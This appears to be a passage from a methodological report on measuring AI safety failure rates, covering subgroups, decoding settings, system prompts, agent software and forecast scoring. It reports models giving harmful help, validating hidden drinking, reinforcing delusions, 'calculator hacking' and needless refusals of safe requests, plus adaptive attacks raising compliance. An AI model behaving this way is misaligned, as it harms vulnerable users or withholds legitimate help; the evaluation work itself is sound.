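Language is easier to study because testers can write the same request in many languages. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes tested two open models in ten languages. Human graders found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. For privacy, however, safeguards did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points on one model and 14 on the other.

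Other studies found larger gaps. *LSR* (2026) reports that the refusal rate for harmful requests was about 90% in English and between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts in five other languages. That study's 24% rate for one set of Yoruba prompts comes from six of 25 responses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 43%.

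Grading errors can create or hide a gap between languages. Vij and colleagues found that their automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. No Yoruba speaker checked the six responses behind the 24% figure.

All three studies gave a model similar harmful requests in each language, so they compare how the model handles such requests across languages. They don't show how often speakers of each language encounter failures, because that also depends on what the speakers ask.

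### Measurements by age

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with a model playing teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and helped develop the 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria by default and 24.9% when a system prompt stated the user's age and asked for extra care. The prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

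Without the prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse also rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back after the chatbot set a limit. A failure rate for teenagers therefore depends on how often they push back, which can't be estimated from the study because its designers chose the behaviours.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) asked multimodal assistants, which take in video and speech, the same 290 questions in children's and adults' voices and found no clear difference in the rate of unsafe responses. This doesn't necessarily mean the assistants are safe for children, since an assistant that ignores whether the speaker is a child would also show no difference, and it would give children answers meant for adults.

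### Working out who is in the group

Logs rarely record whether a user is 14 or suicidal, so a developer has to infer such traits. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), Gemini wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 3.6% to 9.5% of its usable answers, depending on the experiment, and Nemotron did so in 23.8% to 39.5%. GPT-4o gave no usable answers in the experiments that included it, so its error rate would be 0% if a developer treated those speakers as children and 100% if the developer treated them as adults.

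Classifier mistakes distort a group's estimated failure rate most when the group is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a made-up example, 100 of a million messages show signs of psychosis. A classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 messages, so only about 8% of the flagged messages are real cases. If the language model fails on 10% of real cases and 0.1% of other messages, the failure rate among flagged messages will be about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the group's true rate.

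The developer can have clinicians review a random sample of the flagged messages and calculate the rate from the confirmed cases. The rate still leaves out people the classifier missed, who may be those who only hint at their distress. The chatbots in SAFE-Teen often failed to act on such hints.

### Counting people or counting queries

A random sample of queries gives heavy users more weight. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had a single conversation, while 837 had at least 100 each, spread over 90 days or more. A random sample of 300 of those 837 had about 125,000 conversations in total. If the other 537 were similar, these heavy users make up 0.03% of users but account for about 7% of the corpus.

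Suppose 990 people send two queries a day each and ten people send 200 each. The model fails 10 times per 100,000 queries for the light users and once per 100,000 for the heavy users. The failure rate over all queries is 5.5 per 100,000, while the average of each person's rate is 9.9 per 100,000. The first figure can be used to predict how many failures the service will produce, and the second describes the typical person's chance of failure on a query. Neither figure shows that a heavy user encounters failures more often, about once every 500 days compared with once every 5,000 for a light user, because the heavy user sends 100 times as many queries.

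Hicke and Tomlinson gave each person equal weight by averaging over a user's active days before averaging over users. This requires a reliable way to link conversations to people, which many public corpora lack.

### Privacy in narrow groups

Narrower groups describe people's circumstances better but make individuals easier to identify. Even if each of the 14 facts in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles had only two possible values, there would be 16,384 combinations, many of which would fit few people or none. Publishing a failure rate for teenagers in one town who ask about self-harm could expose one of them even without naming anyone.

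Hicke and Tomlinson reported figures only for sets of more than 200 users. A rule like this protects people but can remove the smallest and most vulnerable groups from the results. Labelling users also creates a sensitive record, because a developer that wants a failure rate for people with psychosis must first mark which users seem to have it.

### Partial pooling

A tester with little data on a group can borrow information from others. Partial pooling combines the group's own result with the average across groups:

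estimate = (k + m · R₀) / (n + m)

A group's failure rate can be estimated as (k + mR₀)/(n + m), where k is the number of failures in the group's n queries and R₀ is the average rate. This is the rate the group would have if the tester added m imaginary queries that fail at the average rate. The estimate stays close to the group's own rate when n is much larger than m, and moves close to the average when n is much smaller. Testers usually estimate m from the data. It is large when the groups differ no more than chance would explain, and small when they differ a lot.

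In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, each of the five languages other than English had between five and eight unsafe responses to 75 prompts. Chance alone would usually produce a wider spread, so a sensible estimate for each is close to their shared rate of 9.3%. English had no unsafe responses to 75 prompts, which looks different enough that pulling its estimate towards 9.3% would be a mistake.

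Pooling can hide a high failure rate in the group a tester is worried about. In the example at the start of this section, the group's true rate was 100 per 100,000 and the average was 2. If the tester has 10,000 queries from the group with 10 failures, and m is also 10,000, the pooled estimate is 51 per 100,000, about half the true rate. Pooling the group with others that face similar risks would distort the estimate less, and publishing the raw counts would let readers see how far pooling moved it.

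More elaborate statistical models pool information about prompts as well as groups. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) fitted one such model to 1.9 million responses from 61 language model configurations in ten languages. The statistical model separates each configuration's general robustness, the difficulty of each prompt, the difficulty of each language, and any extra difficulty a prompt has in a particular language. The paper found that 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, so testers cannot assume that English is always safest.

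### The average or the worst group

One model can have the lower overall failure rate while another has the lower rate for the worst-off group. In this made-up comparison, the small group again sends 1% of queries, and the figures are failures per 100,000.

| | Small group | Everyone else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 10 | 3 | 3.1 |

Model A produces fewer failures in total, but Model B's failures are spread more evenly across groups, and the failure rate for its worst-off group is a tenth of the rate for Model A's. If all failures are equally bad and the aim is to minimize them, A is better. If the developer wants to promise that no group faces more than 20 failures per 100,000, only B meets that limit. B may also cause less total harm if the small group's failures are more serious, such as encouraging suicide rather than giving a wrong recipe.

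The worst group's rate is harder to estimate than the average, because the group with the highest measured rate tends to be one whose sample contained more failures than expected by chance. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time for each of 20 groups, and the tester samples 500 queries from each. The worst group will typically show nine or ten failures, a measured rate of nearly 2%, even though all the groups have the same true rate.

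The result also depends on how the tester divides users into groups. Splitting a group cannot lower the highest rate, and repeated splitting can produce a group of one person whose only query failed, which has a rate of 100%. The tester therefore has to choose the groups before seeing the results. Comparing upper confidence limits instead of raw rates helps the tester avoid overlooking a small group that happened to have no failures, because its limit stays high until the tester runs more of its queries.

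## Setting decoding parameters and system prompts

Two teams can send the same 10,000 prompts to the same model, use the same grader, and measure different failure rates without either team making a mistake. One team may have run the model at temperature 0 with no system prompt, while the other used temperature 1 and a system prompt telling the model to act as a friendly companion. In the notation D(x, s), they used the same queries x under different serving conditions s, so they measured different things.

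A tester has three options:

- Fix one setting and state it. Other people can then repeat the test, and it's a fair way to compare models, but the rate applies only to that setting.
- Copy the setting of a deployed product, if the claim is about that product's users.
- Average over the settings in use, if the claim is about a model that people reach through many products or modes.

For the third option, the tester needs to run each query with the setting it arrived with. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of queries are hard, and that a model fails on 1% of hard queries at low reasoning effort and 0.1% at high effort. It fails on 0.01% of easy queries at either effort level. People choose high effort for 80% of hard queries and 10% of easy ones, so the true rate is 37 failures per 100,000 queries. High effort makes up 17% of all traffic. A tester who assigns high effort at random to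 17% of queries will get 94 failures per 100,000, because most of the hard queries will run at low effort.

### How decoding settings change the answer

A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. If a token has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

pᵢ^(1/T)

Suppose a model's response to a harmful request can start in only two ways, and at temperature 1 it starts with a refusal 80% of the time and with compliance 20% of the time. The chance of compliance falls to about 6% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the model always refuses.

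Top-p removes unlikely tokens. The software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the top-p value, then draws from that set. If the refusal had a probability of 96%, a top-p of 0.95 would keep only the refusal and remove the 4% chance of compliance. Even a top-p close to 1 can therefore hide the rare failures a tester is looking for. A real response involves hundreds of token choices, so the effect on the whole response is harder to predict.

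Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. There is no similar formula for its effect on a failure rate, because more reasoning changes the text that the final answer builds on. Measuring that effect requires running the test at each level.

Greedy decoding can badly distort a failure rate. Suppose 1% of prompts each produce a failure 20% of the time at temperature 1, and the rest never do. Sampling at that temperature gives a failure rate of 0.2%. If the tester takes only the most likely response to each prompt, every response is acceptable and the measured rate is zero. Greedy decoding can also overstate the rate. If those same prompts failed 60% of the time, sampling would give 0.6% and taking the most likely response would give 1%.

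Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the lower temperature is what the tester wants to study. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions at temperature 1, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions from one-third to 1, so its average score is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly where that chance was above 50% and always answers incorrectly elsewhere, so the score rises to 75%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that averaging several responses reduces noise without changing the expected score, whereas lowering the temperature changes it.

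### More prompts or more responses

A tester who samples at the deployed temperature has to decide how to spend a limited number of responses. With n prompts and k responses to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

[Var(p) + E(p(1 − p)) / k] / n

Here p is a prompt's elicitation probability. Var(p) measures how much that probability varies between prompts, and E(p(1 − p)) is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second term, while sampling more prompts reduces both. If only the total number of responses is limited, one response per prompt gives the most precise estimate.

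*How Low Can You Go* (2026) expresses the loss from repeating prompts in terms of ρ, the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. The k responses to one prompt are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example where 1% of prompts fail 20% of the time, ρ is about 0.2, so ten responses to one prompt are worth about 3.6 responses to different prompts. Even an unlimited number would be worth only about five. With 10,000 responses in total, the standard error is 0.045 percentage points for 10,000 prompts and 0.075 for 1,000 prompts with ten responses each.

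Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar effect in practice on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Sending each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls for new questions first and then for alternative wordings.

Repeating prompts makes more sense when new ones are expensive or scarce. If obtaining a prompt costs c times as much as generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt is about

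√(c(1 − ρ) / ρ)

For a prompt that costs 25 times as much as a response, perhaps because a clinician has to write it, this gives about ten responses per prompt when ρ is 0.2. A developer with only 50 messages from suicidal users should also run each message many times. But Miller's analysis shows that more responses per prompt barely reduce the variance once its second term, E(p(1 − p)) / k, is much smaller than Var(p).

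Repeats are also valuable when two models answer the same fixed set of prompts. Some prompts are hard for both models, so much of the variation between prompts cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the randomness of the responses becomes the main source of noise. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one response per problem, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected by comparing the models' overall scores is about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many responses lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

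The right choice is also different for a claim about one prompt. To find out whether someone who keeps resending a particular jailbreak will succeed, the tester has to send it many times.

### Refusals at different temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how consistently four small open models refuse harmful requests. The 876 requests came from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that flipped, meaning the five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

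| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Temperature 0 doesn't make a model deterministic, so the first row isn't zero. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen suspects that tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic cause the variation. The grader also gave mixed labels to identical responses, for nine of the 154 requests where all five Qwen 2.5 responses were the same.

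A higher flip rate does not imply a higher failure rate. Labels were least consistent at temperature 1.0 for three of the four models, yet full compliance was also lowest at that temperature, at 3.0%. Larsen cautions that this may not mean the models are safer, because responses at high temperature may be too incoherent to help with the request.

For the same reason, we should be careful with Larsen's recommendation to use lower temperatures in safety-critical products. Low temperatures made these models more consistent, but a model can be consistent by complying with a harmful request every time. Larsen also recommends sampling at least three responses per prompt, because one response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 matched the majority of five only 90.3% of the time. This is good advice for deciding whether a particular prompt is safe. When estimating an average failure rate, however,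 random variation in single responses tends to average out across prompts, so a tester would usually do better to use the extra responses on new prompts.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of temperature depends on the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave 440 unsafe requests to two small models and to versions of them fine-tuned on harmless data. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average rate of harmful responses from the Llama models but made no discernible difference for the Mistral models. A tester therefore can't use a standard correction to convert a rate from one temperature to another. This makes published results hard to compare, since they cite safety benchmarks that used temperatures of 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0.

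These models all have at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more or less sensitive. Messing recommends treating temperature as a deliberate choice, like the dose of a drug, and reporting how the result changes with it. This is more informative than averaging over a few arbitrary temperatures. An average is useful only if its weights reflect how often people use each setting.

### Settings in public chat corpora

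An analyst who counts failures in the original responses of a public corpus needs to know the decoding settings that produced them. WildChat recorded its settings for each message. Kireyev found that at least 99.6% of the conversations in each WildChat group in the refusal study used a temperature and top-p of 1.0. The LMSYS website let users change the temperature from a default of 0.7 and the top-p from a default of 1.0, but did not record their choices.

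This limits what we can learn from repeated prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Vicuna-13B refused a request for a violent gangster's speech in one conversation and answered the same request in another. The difference could be chance, or one user could have changed a decoding parameter. In WildChat, a different setting is a much less likely explanation.

Replaying a corpus with a new model avoids some of this problem, because the tester chooses the settings for the new response. But the tester can't learn the right settings from either corpus. WildChat's temperature of 1.0 was the default on a research website, and a current product may use a different temperature.

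### What a system prompt changes

System prompts can greatly affect failure rates. In the SAFE-Teen tests, for example, chatbots failed far less often when the system prompt included the user's age and an instruction to take extra care. A system prompt could reduce failures by helping the model recognise dangerous requests, or just by making it more cautious about everything.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tried to separate these explanations. They tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, such as ones that favour answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each family came in three levels of clarity, from a vague priority to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases. They then compared two rates: H, the share of unsafe requests that the model refused, and F, the share of safe requests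 that it refused. From these they calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate safe from unsafe requests. A lower c means the model refuses safe and unsafe requests alike more readily.

System prompts mainly changed c. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it was lower with the latter for all 13 models. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more readily, but had no significant effect on d′. Some prompt families affected d′, though the differences were smaller and less consistent.

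The table shows how this shift would affect a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average. The figures are based on an assumed 100,000 queries, of which 100 are harmful and 1,000 are safe but look sensitive.

| | Prompt favours answering | Prompt favours refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 74% | 82% |
| Safe but sensitive requests refused | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 26 | 18 |
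| Needless refusals | 40 | 67 |

If a failure means not refusing a harmful request, the second prompt reduces the failure rate by almost a third. If needless refusals also count as failures, the second prompt raises the total from 66 to 85 per 100,000. A team that reports only missed refusals and a team that reports only needless ones could therefore disagree about which system prompt is safer. Even the rate of missed refusals is only a rough measure of harm, because a model that doesn't refuse may ask a question or offer a safe alternative.

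The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. Gupta and Tanwisuth used 850 requests for this analysis on the ten open models, but only 28 to 30 on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human rater agreed with the automated label on 72 of 105 responses from these three models.

Small differences in a system prompt's wording can also greatly affect safety, even when nobody intends them to. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 160 messages in which a troubled user asks for support with something unhealthy, such as hiding their drinking from their family, and selected 80 of them. Six models answered these messages with no system prompt, with a prompt asking for a supportive and friendly companion, and with a prompt asking the companion to "strongly validate the user's feelings".

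The supportive prompt had no significant effect on safety scores, but the strongly validating one lowered them sharply for Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Some responses explained how to dispose of the bottles unnoticed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 showed no significant drop. Lalwani and Salam asked for messages that a safe assistant should not simply agree with, so the results don't show how often a companion app would fail. But a developer who has tested one friendly system prompt can't assume that a warmer one is equally safe, or that two models will react to it in the same way.

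### The effect of agent software

Software that turns a model into an agent adds its own instructions, supplies tools and may call the model several times before giving an answer. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested five such programs built for scientific work. They compared each agent with the same model on its own, using 50 requests that asked for a chemical to be made more harmful, for example more toxic. They sent each request to each system three times at a temperature of 0.6 and counted the request as successful if any of the three responses was harmful.

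GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the requests without agent software, 20% with ChemToolAgent, and 24% with Biomni. The requests contained no jailbreak. The table shows the change in percentage points for each model.

| Agent software | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
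| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Each of the 50 requests accounts for 2 percentage points, so most of the small changes could easily be chance. The increases for GPT-5.2 with ChemToolAgent and Biomni are too large to be easily explained by chance, though the true rate behind the 20% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. That figure is also a share of requests, not responses. If ten of the 50 requests produced a harmful response at least once in three tries, between 7% and 20% of responses were harmful.

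Agent software hardly changed how often GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in the table, complied with direct requests. But when an attacker model kept rewriting the requests based on Luna's responses, Luna's compliance rate rose from 2% without agent software to between 8% and 30% with it. An encouraging result on direct requests therefore doesn't show that a model will resist adaptive attacks.

Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the software caused the changes. Until someone finds out, a company that builds an agent has to test the whole agent, and retest it after changing the instructions or tools. The failure rate that the model's developer measured is a poor substitute, because the same software can have a large effect on one model and none on another.

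### The same prompts through an API and a chat interface

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly to a model. Most people use a chat interface, where the company may add a system prompt, filters and other software. Two studies in 2026 compared APIs with chat interfaces.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot interface. They used nine benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy, and ran every item five times. They turned off memory and personalisation, opened a new browser session for each query, and sent matching prompts within seconds of each other. They also turned off tools such as web search, except on Gemini, where they could only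 instruct the model not to search.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface, and it was higher for all seven systems. A drop of that size from 95% accuracy would raise the failure rate from 5% to 8.4%, an increase of about two-thirds. Some gaps were much larger than the average. On one test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API. The systems also ranked differently in the API and the interface, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the two rankings.

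Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the interface by adding system prompts that other people had published as the companies' own. The average absolute gap went from 6.5 to 6.4 points, which could easily be chance. The prompts did make the API's repeated answers less consistent, close to the interface's level. In separate tests on two benchmarks, changing the temperature or top-p had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one of eight tests, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points.

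The companies don't confirm which version of a model their chat products use, so some of the comparisons may be between different models. That, rather than the interface, might explain the remaining gap. The study also used benchmark questions, many from a reduced set that its makers chose as especially informative, so the gap for ordinary conversations could be larger or smaller.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied longer conversations of 20 turns each. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracy theories and delusions of grandeur, and another model, Kimi K2, played the user. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on every opening message through both the API and the chat interface, making 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every response for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion,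 and helpful ones, such as suggesting outside support.

ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and went the other way. An outsider who used the ChatGPT-4o gap to correct ChatGPT-5's API result would have made the estimate for the chat interface worse.

Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, and the two assistants' grades agreed only moderately. The results are therefore better evidence that the two routes can differ than of how large the difference is.

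Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with results another project collected in August using the same opening messages. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. A change elsewhere in the tests, such as in the simulated user, could explain the reversal, but this is less likely because ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same. When a model name can refer to different versions, a reported failure rate needs a date and may be out of date within weeks.

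### What outsiders can reconstruct

The table shows how far somebody outside the company can get by working through the API.

| Part of the service | What an outsider can do | What the outsider can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Choose a dated version, if the company offers one | Whether the chat product uses the same version |
| Temperature, top-p and reasoning effort | Set whichever ones the API offers | Which values the product uses |
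| System prompt | Add a published or leaked copy | Whether the copy is complete and current |
| Tools | Connect similar ones | Whether they return the same results |
| Filters, memory and routing | Build rough imitations | What the company's own versions do |

Routing matters especially for safety tests. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and outsiders cannot test this at scale through the API. The API may therefore differ most from the product in the conversations most likely to involve a serious failure.

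Testing through the chat interface includes all these parts, even though the tester can't see them separately. But it is slow, and the companies' terms may restrict automated use. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, collecting 100,000 responses would take 83 days, and the service might change in that time. The interface is practical for testing failures that happen at least once in a few hundred responses, but not ones that happen a few times per 100,000.

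A sensible compromise is to run every prompt through the API and a random subset through the product as well. If the rates of common failures differ, the tester should not present the API result as a rate for the product. If they match, that gives some support for using the API, though the rates of rare failures could still differ.

A company can reproduce its own service much more accurately than outsiders can, because it has the real system prompt and software. Even so, OpenAI's largest errors in forecasting ChatGPT's failure rates came mostly from reproducing the service imperfectly.

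### System prompts written by many operators

A model developer that sells API access has no single deployed setting to copy, because thousands of operators (the companies and individuals who build on the model) may each write their own system prompt. As with groups of users, the overall failure rate is the average of the operators' rates, weighted by each operator's share of the traffic.

If its agreements with operators permit, the developer should sample whole requests from its logs, keeping each query with its system prompt. Pairing queries and system prompts at random would produce combinations that rarely occur, such as a question about a tax return sent to a companion app.

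The precision of the estimate depends on the number of operators sampled as well as the number of queries. Suppose failure rates differ between operators with a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000, and the developer picks five operators at random, in proportion to their traffic. The standard error will be at least 4.5 per 100,000, however many queries the developer runs for each operator. With 50 operators, that minimum falls to 1.4. Messing's variance formula likewise treats different wordings and different agent software as variants of the prompt, and the variance they contribute shrinks only when the tester adds more variants.

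A few unusual operators can account for most failures. Suppose a companion app with a strongly validating system prompt has 2% of the traffic and fails 500 times per 100,000 responses, while every other operator's product fails 5 times per 100,000. The overall rate is about 15 per 100,000, and the app causes two-thirds of the failures. A sample of ten operators drawn in proportion to their traffic would miss the app 82% of the time. The developer can reduce this risk by grouping operators by type, such as customer service, coding and companionship, testing several from each group, and weighting the results by traffic. The developer can also test more operators from the types that seem risky, as long as the weights correct for this.

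If the developer can't read the operators' system prompts, it can write realistic ones for each kind of product. The resulting failure rates are estimates for those invented prompts, and the developer should publish the range of rates across them as well as any average. The developer also can't know what future operators will write, so a claim about all possible system prompts would need the kind of worst-case testing that developers use to assess a model against attackers.

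An individual operator can estimate its failure rate much more easily than the developer can estimate a rate across all operators. The operator knows its own system prompt, decoding settings and tools, so it can test that one configuration on its own users' queries. The developer's average may be many times higher or lower than the operator's own rate.

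## Recording the choice and checking it after release

Readers can work out why an operator's failure rate differs from the model developer's only if both organizations record the choices behind their figures. The table shows such a record for an invented service, a general chatbot that a phone company offers its customers. The company is about to switch to a new model and wants to know how often that model will cite a source that doesn't exist.

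| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population and product | Adult customers in Britain who use the chat app in English |
| Unit and failure | One response, which fails if it cites a book, article or web page that doesn't exist |
| Source and dates of queries | Conversation prefixes from the app, 1 to 28 September 2026 |
| Exclusions | Users who refuse data sharing, and conversations with attachments: together 26% of responses |
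| Sampling rule | Random draws of 20,000 requests that ask for sources and 80,000 other queries |
| Weights | 0.25 for requests that ask for sources (5% of use), 1.19 for other queries (95%) |
| Model version | Snapshot of 12 October 2026 |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, medium reasoning effort, one response per prefix |
| System prompt and tools | Prompt version 31, published in full; web search on; memory off, although the live app uses it |
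| Grader | A named model version with published instructions, which caught 188 of 200 known failures; staff confirmed every response it flagged |
| Result | 24.5 failures per 100,000 responses, 95% interval 17 to 32 |
| Period of validity | Until 31 January 2027, or until a listed change happens |

The model failed on 60 of the 20,000 requests for sources and 8 of the 80,000 other queries, which gives a weighted failure rate of 24.5 per 100,000 queries.

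The interval covers only sampling error. If the model fails three times as often on the excluded 26% of responses, the rate for all customers is about 37 per 100,000, above the top of the interval. The grader also missed 6% of known failures, so the rate for the covered traffic is probably closer to 26 per 100,000. Readers can make these adjustments because the record includes the excluded share and the grader's results.

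### From an estimate to a decision

Zhao's hypothetical record for a customer-support assistant has most of the same fields, but it leads to a decision. In the case described earlier, the service doesn't pass with an estimated failure rate of 1.8% because the upper 95% bound of 2.9% is above the 2.5% limit. Zhao notes that this doesn't prove the true rate is above 2.5%. The company may have too little evidence. With 25 failures in 1,400 independent conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper bound would be just under 2.5% and the service would pass.

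Zhao's unit is a whole conversation, so the record needs some extra entries. A conversation can end with an answer, a transfer to staff, the customer giving up or a length limit, and the company has to decide how to count each ending. It also has to record which conversations share a customer or a billing incident, because their outcomes may not be independent. Nobody has yet tested Zhao's full framework on a real service.

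An acceptance rule also has to account for repeated testing. A service with a true failure rate of exactly 2.5% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company tests ten such versions, at least one has about a 40% chance of passing.

### Freezing and scoring a forecast

The phone company's figure of 24.5 is a forecast, because no customer has used the new model yet. To test it fairly, the company should, before release, file the forecast, the grader's instructions, the dates of the later measurement and the scoring rule with a public registry that dates the entry. Williams and colleagues did this on the Open Science Framework and set the measurement window at 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release.

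After release, the company draws a random sample of real responses from the same population and runs the same grader on them. If it finds 41 failures in 100,000 responses, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, which is more than sampling error would usually produce.

This doesn't yet show that the September queries were unrepresentative. To find out, the company can replay the new model on its own recent traffic, as OpenAI did. If that gives 38 failures per 100,000, the change in queries accounts for a factor of about 1.55 (38 ÷ 24.5), and the test conditions, such as having memory turned off, account for a factor of about 1.1 (41 ÷ 38).

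A company with several forecasts also needs a way to score them. Suppose K of N responses fail and the forecast failure rate was f. The binomial negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −[K · ln f + (N − K) · ln(1 − f)]

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the observed count, apart from a term that is the same for every forecast. Dividing it by N gives the score per response described earlier, and lower is again better.

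The table scores three forecasts for a failure that occurred 20 times in 100,000 responses.

| Forecast per 100,000 | Multiplicative error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.2 | 195.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 190.3 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 196.5 |

The forecast of 40 has a smaller multiplicative error than the forecast of 9, but a worse NLL. Multiplicative error depends only on the ratio, while NLL also depends on the size of the gap, and 40 is further from 20 than 9 is. A safety team might prefer the forecast of 40 anyway, because underestimating a risk can be more dangerous than overestimating it.

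The two scores can also give different answers about which forecast was worst. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking had by far the largest multiplicative error. But that error adds only about 73 to the NLL per 100,000 responses compared with a perfect forecast, while the error for fabricated facts, a much more common failure, adds about 105.

Williams and colleagues used NLL for their formal tests because it matches how the counts arise and because forecasting the true rate gives the best score on average. If a developer publishes the counts, readers can calculate both NLL and multiplicative error.

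### What each version of OpenAI's forecast can show

A registered forecast's value as evidence depends on what the forecasters knew when they wrote it. OpenAI's comparison for GPT-5.4 went through three versions. The table shows the number of categories in which the replay's forecasts had a better NLL than each alternative's. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the observed one if neither method were better.

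| Version | Better than the previous model's rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4. They had no significant advantage over either alternative, so this release doesn't show that OpenAI could beat simpler methods in time for such a decision.

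After the release, the team made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The categories, measurement window, hypotheses and tests stayed the same, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. These forecasts can therefore test whether the improved method predicts data its developers haven't seen, but not whether OpenAI would have had equally good forecasts before release. People had also been using GPT-5.4 for more than a month, so the team could have picked up hints about its behaviour.

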